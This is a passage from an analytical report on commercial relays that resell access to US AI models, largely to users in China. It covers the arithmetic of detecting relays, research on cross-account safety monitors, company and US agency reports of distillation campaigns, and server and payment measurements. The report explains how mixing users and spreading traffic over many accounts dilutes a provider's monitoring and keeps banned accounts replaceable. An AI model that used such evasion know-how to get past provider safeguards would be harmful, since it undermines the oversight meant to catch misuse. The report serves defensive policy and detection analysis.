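With these numbers, the rate is 0.5% + 19.5%/50, or 0.89%. The bad user's excess is now 50 times smaller, and the account looks like a slightly unusual customer's.

The formula also gives the pool size needed to hide a bad user. If the provider reviews accounts with a flag rate above a threshold *t*, the bad user escapes once *n* is larger than (*q* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*). At a threshold of 5%, five users are enough, and at 1%, 40 are needed. To catch the pool of 50, the provider would have to set the threshold below 0.89%, which is less than twice the ordinary rate, and many honest customers would exceed it by chance. An honest customer who sends 200 requests can expect one flag but has about a 26% chance of getting two or more. Two flags in 200 is a rate of 1%, so the provider would be reviewing roughly a quarter of its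 honest customers of that size.

A better test would consider volume. If each of the 50 people sends 200 requests through a single account, the provider should see about 89 flags in 10,000 requests, against 50 if everyone were harmless. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. But relays use many accounts. If a relay spreads the same traffic evenly over 50 accounts, each sends 200 requests and collects about 1.8 flags on average, compared with 1 for an honest account. A rule that reviews any account with at least two flags would then catch a little over half of the relay's accounts, along with a quarter of the honest ones. Mixing users and spreading them over accounts is therefore much worse for the provider than mixing alone. Even if the provider picks out one of these accounts, it still doesn't know which of the 50 people to worry about.

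Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a defence against dilution. For each user they kept up to 30 of the most suspicious past requests, however old, and showed them together to a language model. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the stronger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the weaker one. Large amounts of innocent filler still produced many false alarms with both models. The defence also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one stable identifier. That assumption fails in a relay, where other customers' requests act as the filler.

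### Replacement

A ban hurts a relay only if replacing the account costs more than the account brought in. Let *e* be what an account earns per day after other expenses, *L* the number of days it lasts and *C* the cost of a new one. The relay can keep buying accounts as long as

*e* × *L* > *C*

For illustration, if an account costs the relay $30 and earns it $5 a day, it pays for itself in six days. If the provider has the same chance of catching each account every day, the relay makes money on average as long as that chance is below one in six.

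Providers can act on either side of the inequality. Suppose an account lasts ten days, brings in $50 and leaves a profit of $20. A stricter identity check that doubles the account's cost from $30 to $60 turns that profit into a $10 loss. Faster detection that cuts the account's life to four days, at the original cost, also produces a $10 loss. The two measures reinforce each other because profitability depends on the ratio of the account's lifetime to its cost.

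| Illustrative case | Cost of an account | Earnings per day | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $5.00 | 6 |
| Identity check doubles the cost | $60 | $5.00 | 12 |
| Relay then raises its earnings by half | $60 | $7.50 | 8 |
| Account opened with a stolen card | $5 | $5.00 | 1 |

The third row gives reason to doubt that either measure would close the market. A relay whose accounts last four days and cost $30 has to earn $7.50 a day from each. With 50 customers per account, that is 15 cents a day per person instead of 10. Account controls work rather like a tax that the relay passes on to its customers, and how many leave depends on how much they want the model and what else they could use. The last row shows that an identity check raises the price of accounts that somebody has to open, but does little about accounts stolen from people who have already passed it.

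This reasoning assumes that the relay must cover its costs from subscriptions. A relay that also sells its customers' conversations can tolerate shorter-lived accounts, and a laboratory collecting training data may accept a loss. The inequality also assumes that new accounts always sell at the same price. A rule like OpenAI's, which lets each person verify only one account, undermines that assumption because every replacement needs a new willing person (or a convincing fake), and accounts may get more expensive as the relay runs out of willing people.

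### Base rates

Faster detection usually means acting on weaker evidence, and relays are rare among customers. An illustrative provider has one million accounts, 1% of which belong to relays. Its detector catches 90% of relay accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 relay accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 honest ones, so a flagged account is slightly more likely to be honest than to belong to a relay.

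If the provider bans every flagged account automatically, more than half of the bans are mistakes. A banned relay loses $30 and buys another account, while an honest software firm may lose the service its product runs on. If relays make up 0.1% of accounts, the same detector flags 900 relay accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

To make nine bans in ten correct at the original 1%, the provider would need to cut false alarms tenfold, to about 0.1%, without losing any detection. Adding a second check is probably easier. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, 8,100 relay accounts and only 99 honest ones would fail both. In practice, errors tend to be related (a travelling consultant with a foreign card may fail several checks at once), so the gain would be smaller. Still, the example suggests using a flag to trigger something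 mild and reversible, such as a human review, a lower usage limit or a request for identification, and banning only accounts that fail that too. An honest customer then loses a few minutes, while the relay has to pay for another verification, which raises *C*.

Automatic bans look even worse when the detector runs repeatedly. If it runs every week and its errors are independent from week to week, it will flag about 41% of honest accounts at least once in a year.

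A provider would also have trouble knowing whether its detector catches 90%. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, built a simulated population of users in which the true attackers were known, and trained a detector on it. On a score that rewards catching attackers without false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the detector got 0.993 when checked against the true labels and 0.313 when checked against the incomplete labels that a real safety team would have. Some of the apparent false alarms were attackers missing from the incomplete labels. This also affects how a provider would interpret the figure of 9,900, because its own records might make the detector look much worse than it is, and it would have trouble telling which flags to trust.

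### Monitoring across accounts

The provider's one large remaining advantage is that it sees every account at once. Researchers have recently tried to use this by looking for related requests across accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for hacking projects whose parts arrive through separate accounts. It gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether to refuse. Most requests never reach that last step, so about 99% of traffic sees almost no delay. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor that reads one conversation at a time. Both wrongly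 refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks. Its performance therefore falls as the share of harmless traffic grows, and a real provider's ratio is probably far higher than 100 to one.

This design is better suited to relays than account histories are, because it groups requests by content, regardless of which account they came through. In a two-month exercise in which people tried to beat it, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different names. However, it only stops requests and does not identify who sent them.

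For distillation, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares whole windows of incoming traffic with past harmless traffic, since an attacker's queries may be mixed with other people's. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tests most thoroughly what such methods miss. Khilar planted simulated 50-account campaigns in real chat data and used monitors that looked for groups of accounts whose questions shifted together. These monitors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that checked accounts one at a time caught almost none.

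Those 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the monitored accounts. When the share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. In the illustrative million-account population, all the relays together make up 1%. An honest team testing a model on a standard set of maths problems from ten accounts also set off the most robust detector, about as often as a real campaign did. Khilar recommends treating an alarm as a lead for human reviewers to investigate.

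Relays may be even harder to detect, because of a bound that Khilar describes. Suppose, again for illustration, that harmless groups which look exactly like the campaign turn up in 20% of weeks, and that the provider will accept false alarms in 1% of weeks. A detector that catches the campaign with probability *p* must also flag a harmless lookalike with probability *p*, so lookalikes alone cause false alarms in 0.2*p* of weeks, and *p* can't exceed 5%. Requests from a relay's customers are real people's requests, so lookalikes for them are common. However, Khilar did not simulate relays, and notes that a relay might still be detectable if it mixes many people's sessions in one account, since few individuals switch between 50 unrelated projects in an afternoon.

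Combining methods gave a more hopeful result. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, as a provider might find from shared payment cards or network addresses, it recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. That test used ideal thresholds and a known campaign size, so a provider should expect less. Still, it suggests that evidence linking accounts is useful beyond the accounts it directly identifies, because each linked group helps to find the rest.

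*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require finding the accounts. It changes the randomness a model uses when it writes, so that the answers given to different accounts are statistically related. Each customer gets answers of normal quality, but someone who collects answers through hundreds of accounts learns less from each extra account. This could slow distillation through a relay, but it would not stop a barred engineer from getting one good answer.

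### What the evidence should look like if this is right

If a relay passes on the content of requests but hides who sent them, we would expect companies to be able to report in detail what relayed customers asked, but to identify those customers mainly when the requests themselves reveal who they are. We would also expect strong content safeguards to push misuse towards weaker models. Regular reports that identify relay customers from account records alone would be evidence against the claim that relays hide who sent the requests.

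If relays can replace banned accounts, bans should move traffic to new accounts and rarely end it. After a stricter identity check, accounts should cost more, and relays should raise their prices or find cheaper inputs, such as stolen logins. A lasting fall in the number of relays without these adjustments would mean that the supply of accounts is tighter than assumed here. Relays under pressure can also raise their earnings without buying another account by swapping in cheaper AI models, so tests should find relays serving cheaper models than the ones they advertise.

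If the base-rate arithmetic is right, any provider that relies on automatic bans should get complaints from honest customers, and providers should gradually move towards staged checks. Older controls on goods and money should show the same pattern as account bans. When the authorities block one buyer, trade should reappear through new firms or neighbouring countries, unless the rules hold the intermediary responsible for its customers.

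## What AI companies and US agencies have reported

Providers can read the requests that relays forward, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each disclosed some of what they found. The US government has also made accusations. Nearly all of these disclosures and accusations concern Chinese laboratories that distil American models. They rarely mention ordinary programmers who use relays, probably because their traffic is too small to stand out and too harmless to publicise.

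### Anthropic's February figures

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It counted over 16 million exchanges: more than 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a long task. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and produce versions of politically sensitive material that would pass Chinese censorship.

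The three totals add up to about 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 per account. Anthropic gives no start or end dates, but even if all the traffic fell within one month, the average account would have sent only 23 requests a day. A programmer using a coding agent can send more than that in an hour, because the agent makes a new request at almost every step. A limit low enough to catch the average account would therefore block many honest customers.

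The number of exchanges per account differed widely between the laboratories. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so each must have carried at least 3,400 exchanges on average. The remaining accounts averaged only about 560 each. A per-account volume limit might have slowed Moonshot down, but it would have done little about MiniMax, which took far more in total.

Some accounts probably also carried other traffic. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The worked example with 50 accounts mixes and spreads requests in the same way, on a much smaller scale. Anthropic says these networks use both its own API and cloud platforms, and that they replace each banned account with a new one, which fits the prediction that bans move traffic without ending it. Anthropic does not say how long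 an account lasted or what it cost, and both figures are needed to work out whether the bans hurt the networks.

### How Anthropic identified the laboratories

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, based on network addresses, request metadata (information sent with a request besides its text), signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases input from other companies that had seen the same actors.

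The content of the requests helped expose the campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look like an attempt to collect training data. In DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked accounts to each other. Anthropic used metadata to trace activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match it with the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

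Anthropic used metadata to trace accounts to individual researchers, which is evidence against the claim that relays hide their customers completely. The published account leaves out what the metadata contained and whether those researchers used a commercial relay or accounts that their own laboratory had opened, so it is hard to tell how much relays reveal. A laboratory is also easier to identify than other relay customers. It sends a great many requests, and one careless engineer can reveal its identity, whereas a programmer who sends twenty requests a day through a relay leaves few clues.

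Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that opens a new model to everyone and tightens its identity checks a month later would therefore be too late to keep such a customer from using it. Anthropic says it could follow the campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's own model. This suggests that some of the accounts kept working after Anthropic noticed them, either because it chose to watch them or because its bans failed.

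### Alibaba, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic responded to the February campaigns partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. A larger campaign began two months later. In a letter of June 10, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, the letter also went to White House officials, and it was the first time Anthropic had accused a major Chinese conglomerate of distillation.

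This campaign's dates allow a firmer estimate of volume. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is still modest for a programmer. The number of accounts is more striking, because this one campaign used slightly more in six weeks than Anthropic had attributed to three laboratories in February. The tighter checks had therefore not exhausted the supply of accounts, though some of the increase may reflect better detection.

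Freifeld does not report how Anthropic connected the accounts to Alibaba, so outsiders have less to go on than they had in February.

OpenAI and Google have disclosed less. The Next Web notes that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in February of distilling its models. OpenAI made the accusation in a memo to a House committee, saying that DeepSeek had reached the models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. That is less than 1% of the total that Anthropic attributed to the three laboratories it accused. The difference doesn't reliably show which models distillers prefer, because Google was describing a single attack and the companies may search for different things.

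All three companies have a commercial reason to complain about being copied, and Anthropic also has a political one. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. It said China's progress is not evidence that the restrictions fail, because that progress depends partly on American models, and distilling them at scale takes advanced chips. Osmonbekov (2026) connected the Alibaba allegation with Anthropic's stock market flotation and the question of whether a frontier laboratory can defend its lead. The flotation also gives Anthropic a reason to stay quiet, since a company about to sell shares gains little by announcing that a rival can copy its product.

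### The White House memo and the joint advisory

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memo on the distillation of American AI models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes his claim that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he conceded that the distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, though they could make similar models and sell them for less.

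The government's public statements about distillation depend on diplomacy as well as on what it knows. The memo came out a few weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing, where people expected him to press for economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Yet Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department put off blacklisting DeepSeek because it did not want to raise tensions with China.

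In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build its new Kimi K3 model. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models and switch quickly between several means of access. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew.

The longest government account followed on September 8, when the NSA (US signals intelligence), CISA (civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI (federal police) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of what the six were doing.

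According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user, and transfer stations. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, software moved the requests to another. The point about aggregators is the most useful for designing controls, because a provider has a contract with an aggregator and can demand that it pass on information about its users, but has no such leverage over a transfer station.

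Sharing subscriptions need not involve distillation. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through software that disguises a user's location. Engineers with a subscription mostly want help with their work, and the agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. An account traced to a Chinese laboratory is therefore evidence that the laboratory broke Anthropic's rules, but not that it was collecting training data.

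The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and share their findings with other providers, cloud companies and aggregators. They suggest warning signs such as heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a whole company. These signs should work fairly well for detecting a team that shares one subscription, but they would miss most of a network like the one in the Alibaba case, where the average account made 26 exchanges a day.

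### Dates that do not fit

Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025, before most of the twelve models existed.

| Release period | Models that the agencies list for DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Before V3 and R1 | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), "GPT-4 Mini" if this means GPT-4o mini (July 2024) |
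| After R1, up to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and "GPT-4 Nano", presumably GPT-4.1 nano (all April), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July 9) |
| After mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 29) |

A charitable explanation is that the agencies meant every version of R1 and V3. DeepSeek released a new R1 in May 2025 and updated V3 up to V3.2 in December, so later American models could have contributed to later versions. In that case, however, the distillation did not end in mid-2025, and the list provides little information about the original models, which caused the alarm in January of that year.

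The same problem affects the agencies' best-known criticism, that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, so the only listed models that could have supplied the data are the three in the first row. None of the three is a reasoning model, although the agencies say that DeepSeek wanted reasoning abilities. OpenAI's o1, the obvious reasoning model to copy at the time, is not among the twelve listed models. The cost figure does deserve scepticism, but for a different reason. According to DeepSeek's technical report, it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments.

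MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so MiniMax could only have used it to improve a later version.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI published it in August 2025 under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could use it without a relay, a false account or a way around a regional restriction. Including it among the targets of malicious distillation mixes lawful research with breaches of contract, and makes it hard to tell how much of the other distillation went through an intermediary.

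These errors do not show that the campaigns never happened. Anthropic had already reported campaigns by four of the six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. But the agencies may have got some of their information from Anthropic, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The errors also make the lists unreliable for establishing which model was trained on which other model's outputs.

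### How much distillation explains

The agencies also call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak, since a company may collect a great deal of data because it is cheap and still owe most of its progress to something else. Before the advisory appeared, Just Security's article, which favours sanctions, acknowledged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

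Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build the open Olmo models, tried to estimate how much distillation matters from Anthropic's February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Moonshot and MiniMax together collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a substantial amount, given that Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable material in the stage of training where a model imitates example answers. Lambert still would not call distillation a crucial factor in the laboratories' results, because answers from a strong model sometimes make the model that learns from them worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem.

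Lambert also argues that changes in training have made distillation less valuable than it was when models learned mostly by imitation. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive. The model in training has to make those attempts itself, so copied answers can give it a good start, especially in a new field, but cannot replace this work. This is not a complete answer to Anthropic, which also saw laboratories use Claude to grade answers and generate tasks for reinforcement learning. Lambert considers the quantities involved too small to matter much.

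The two sides disagree most directly about Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, judges that Fable probably had no impact because of the timing. Customers could use Fable only from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1, which gave Moonshot about 18 days to query it before releasing K3 on July 16. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a laboratory can start collecting from a new model almost at once, so Moonshot might have added some of Fable's answers in a late round of training. It seems much less likely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities.

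Kevin Xu, who visited the accused labs, argues in Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* that they distill mainly because they are short of good data. China has few firms like those selling expert-written training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and an independent lab cannot draw on data from a parent company's products. Xu expects that cutting off distillation would set the labs back only temporarily, because a data industry is far easier to build than a chip industry. This seems plausible, but even a temporary setback may help a policy meant to preserve a lead of months.

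The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter, and Moonshot had not answered Johnson when the Kimi K3 story appeared. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the accusation when Nature published its R1 paper in September 2025. It denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages containing text generated by OpenAI's models.

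The Chinese government responded on the industry's behalf on July 27, after the accusation about Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce calls the charges baseless and a double standard. It says that many American companies distil Chinese models and that the United States ignores the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That interval is poor evidence for either side. A Chinese model released a few weeks after an American one, as K3 was after Fable, can hardly have drawn much on it, but could have drawn heavily on earlier models. The ministry is right that the American side has published little evidence that others can check, but it also has an obvious interest in preventing sanctions on Chinese companies.

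### Campaigns missing from the counts

The company figures include only detected activity. If the attribution is correct, Claude alone received at least about 45 million distillation exchanges across the February and June cases. The agencies' total, billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, is too imprecise to refine that minimum. These figures are not enough to calculate what share of distillation the providers catch or how much of their total traffic comes through relays.

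The advisory suggests that the February count was incomplete. According to the agencies, Alibaba was distilling Claude in late 2025, and StepFun between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic named neither company in February. It may have missed them, or it may have known and chosen not to publish. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had seen. Before that allegation became public, Xu had taken Alibaba's absence as a sign that Anthropic had not caught it, and had reasoned that laboratories inside large technology groups had less need to distil.

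Large campaigns are also more likely to be detected, as they were in Khilar's simulations. Relays that each serve a few hundred programmers and no laboratory would probably never appear in reports like these, even if there were many of them.

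## What network scans and payment records show

A relay has to accept connections from its customers, advertise its prices and take payments. Outsiders can observe some of this, so they can find relays that no provider has reported, including small ones that serve only programmers. In 2026 three companies published measurements of this activity: Team Cymru, a security firm that tracks internet traffic; Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency; and Vectoral, which sells fraud detection to AI companies.

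All three stand to gain if the problem looks large. Chainalysis, for example, sells tools that help identify who owns a cryptocurrency wallet, as ICIJ's *Tracing firms say Binance's clean-up claims left out key crime stats* explains. Vectoral screens new customers for sanctions problems. Their interpretations therefore need more care, though this is no reason to reject their counts.

### Counting the servers

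Team Cymru scanned the internet and identified relays largely by the software they ran. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days and that the total had passed 80,000 by September 23. The number of relays in operation may not have grown sevenfold, because a longer scan finds more servers and may count a relay twice if its address changes.

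Of the first 10,867 relays, 9,456 ran a program called sub2api, 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service, and 58 ran something else. The same developer publishes both programs on GitHub. The latest version of sub2api turns paid subscriptions into API access that several people can share, bills each user separately and lets the operator audit prompts.

Team Cymru's first count is roughly a count of installations of two programs, and other relays use different ones. Matt Lenhard of Vectoral found that almost every relay he examined ran either one-api or new-api (*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, 2026). The security company SOCRadar cites an audit in which 11 of 17 unauthorised services used one-api or new-api. If these samples are typical, Team Cymru's first scan missed much of the commercial market.

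Adding one-api and new-api to the scan would instead overcount relays, because many companies run them lawfully to put their own accounts behind one gateway and track spending. Even a server running sub2api may belong to a few friends splitting a subscription, which breaks the provider's rules but is not really a business.

Team Cymru also examined 100 of the servers more closely and found that they mostly relayed traffic from China to Western AI services, according to *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026). If the sample was random, this is good evidence about the first batch but weaker evidence about the roughly 70,000 servers found later.

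### Traffic through one cluster

The researchers then measured traffic through a cluster of relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 of these relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1.

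The researchers say the volume sent to Anthropic could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying. They could not read the prompts or answers, so they could not tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. Ordinary programming could easily produce the lopsided ratio, even if the ratio looks suspicious.

A coding agent works in steps, and the model keeps no memory between them. At every step the agent has to send the conversation again, including the files it has read and the model's earlier answers. Suppose the first request has size *s*, each step adds an amount *a* to the history, and each answer has size *r*. Over *n* steps, the agent uploads *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 and downloads *nr*, so

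upload / download = (*s* + *a*(*n* − 1)/2) / *r*

The ratio rises with the length of the session. Since the history includes the model's answers, *a* is at least as large as *r*, so the ratio is at least (*n* − 1)/2. A session of 117 steps would reach 58 to 1 even if the agent sent no files, and files and test results in the history would bring it to that level much sooner. The ratio falls when agents shorten a history that grows too long, or when an answer arrives a few words at a time, because each piece carries extra data. The formula can't predict an exact ratio, but it shows that an ordinary long session can produce 58 to 1.

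In the simplest kind of distillation, someone sends short questions and asks for full reasoning. They get back more text than they send, so the ratio of input to output should be below one. The 17 relays' traffic is therefore evidence against that kind of distillation, at least as their main use, but it is consistent with other kinds. A laboratory that collects examples of Claude doing agentic work would produce the same pattern as a programmer, and so would one that has Claude grade long answers and return a short score. Anthropic reported both practices in February.

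At four characters per token, 1.4 gigabytes of plain text is about 350 million tokens, so in eight days these relays collected less than 2% as much text as Olmo 3's developers used for training by imitation. The total could be a few times larger if the traffic was compressed, and Team Cymru may have seen only part of it. Still, the volume is at least as consistent with a group of programmers using the models heavily as with a laboratory collecting training data quickly.

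Most of the customers' traffic is unaccounted for. A relay that only forwards requests should send out about as much as its customers send in, but the 81 gigabytes that went directly to Anthropic are less than 1% of the 14 terabytes that customers uploaded. The rest may have gone to other providers, reached Anthropic through another intermediary, or had nothing to do with a frontier model. The customers' own ratio was only about 2 to 1, which suggests a mixture of uses, perhaps including some with large downloads, such as image generation. The 58 to 1 ratio describes a small and possibly unusual part of the cluster.

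### Advertised prices and claimed traffic

Vectoral studied the prices that relays advertise. In June 2026 Lenhard was tracking 49 relays, and the ten cheapest advertised median discounts of 94% to 98% from the providers' list prices. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is about 0.13 yuan, or two US cents, per dollar of credit, in line with the other discounts. Lenhard converts the offer to "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic, but the 0.13 appears to be the price in yuan.

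A relay that paid list price for access could not sell at a 98% discount for long, so a relay that keeps offering that discount must have cheaper inputs or be delivering something other than what it advertises. A price list alone doesn't show which. It is also weak evidence about the typical customer, who may avoid the cheapest sellers.

Lenhard's figures on traffic are less reliable. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, identifies a Chinese forum thread as the main source for Lenhard's article. One user in that thread claimed to have received 20 terabytes on a relay's first day online, and said that a new relay might get 100. Team Cymru's cluster provides a rough check. Its 304 relays exchanged about 21 terabytes with customers in China and Hong Kong over eight days, or less than 9 gigabytes per relay per day. The forum user's 20 terabytes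 is more than 2,000 times that. Perhaps this relay was exceptional, or the traffic was not mainly text, but the figure is not a sound basis for estimating the size of the market.

Lenhard also reports, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, that the ten busiest relays drew a combined 3.6 million visits a month. Those visits could have come from 3.6 million people who each looked once, or from 120,000 who checked their balance every day. Web visits are also a poor measure of model use, because a programmer's software can send thousands of requests without anyone opening the relay's website.

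### Following the payments

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Most of these took stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Relays also took conventional payments, including those made through China's WeChat and Alipay.

The headline of a Taiwanese news report, *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款* (方, 2026), gives this as 40% of transactions, but the survey counted services. A relay that accepts stablecoins may still earn nearly all its money through Alipay. The share of services is also uncertain. A random sample of 100 would only put it somewhere between 30% and 50%, and nobody has a complete list of relays from which to draw one.

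Cryptocurrency payments are useful to investigators because they are usually recorded on a public ledger, the blockchain, which lists the sending and receiving wallets. An investigator first needs the address of a wallet that belongs to a relay, and can sometimes get one by starting a purchase. The ledger then shows which other wallets have paid it. Tracing is harder when relays take payments through hosted services or outside processors, which 方 says they often do, because a processor may collect money for many unrelated merchants in the same wallet. Chainalysis says investigators can still connect relays, customers and processors.

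Connecting a wallet to China involves more guesswork, since the ledger does not record where anyone lives. Analysts can look at which exchanges a wallet deals with, when it is active, or the language of a name its owner registered. These clues can mislead, because a Chinese engineer in Singapore may look much like one in Shenzhen, and a broker may pay on behalf of customers in several countries. Chainalysis therefore refers to "suspected" Chinese-linked wallets.

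Chainalysis found that payments from these wallets rise above normal levels in the days after American companies launch new models. It suggests that buyers want quick access to the new capabilities, but adds that its data "cannot confirm the cause". The timing would fit a laboratory like MiniMax, which quickly switched to a new Claude model, but it would equally fit thousands of programmers who had read about the launch, or relays that held a sale to coincide with it.

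Two comparisons would help to separate these explanations. If payments from wallets elsewhere rise just as sharply, the pattern shows only that new models are popular. The size of the payments matters too, because a laboratory collecting millions of answers should spend far more than a programmer topping up a balance. Without such evidence, the payments suggest only that demand for relays responds to new American models, which is not enough to support the article's headline calling this the market behind China's "AI model distillation boom".

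Chainalysis also says the US government bars users in China, although for most of them the bar is company policy. The difference matters to payment firms because processing a payment for someone who broke Anthropic's terms is very different from processing one for a sanctioned company.

Tracing also misses payments to the 60% of surveyed relays that take no cryptocurrency, and Alipay payments to the other 40%, because none of these appear on a public ledger. WeChat and Alipay probably hold better information about those customers than any blockchain does, but American investigators can't easily get it.

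### From servers to users and harm

The server count is a poor basis for estimating the number of users. The cluster had about 13 Chinese or Hong Kong addresses for each relay, which would imply roughly a million users across 80,000 relays. But the researchers may have studied this cluster because it was busy, while many of the 80,000 servers may be idle. A whole office can share one address, and one person can use several in a day. A customer may also buy from three relays, or may be another relay.

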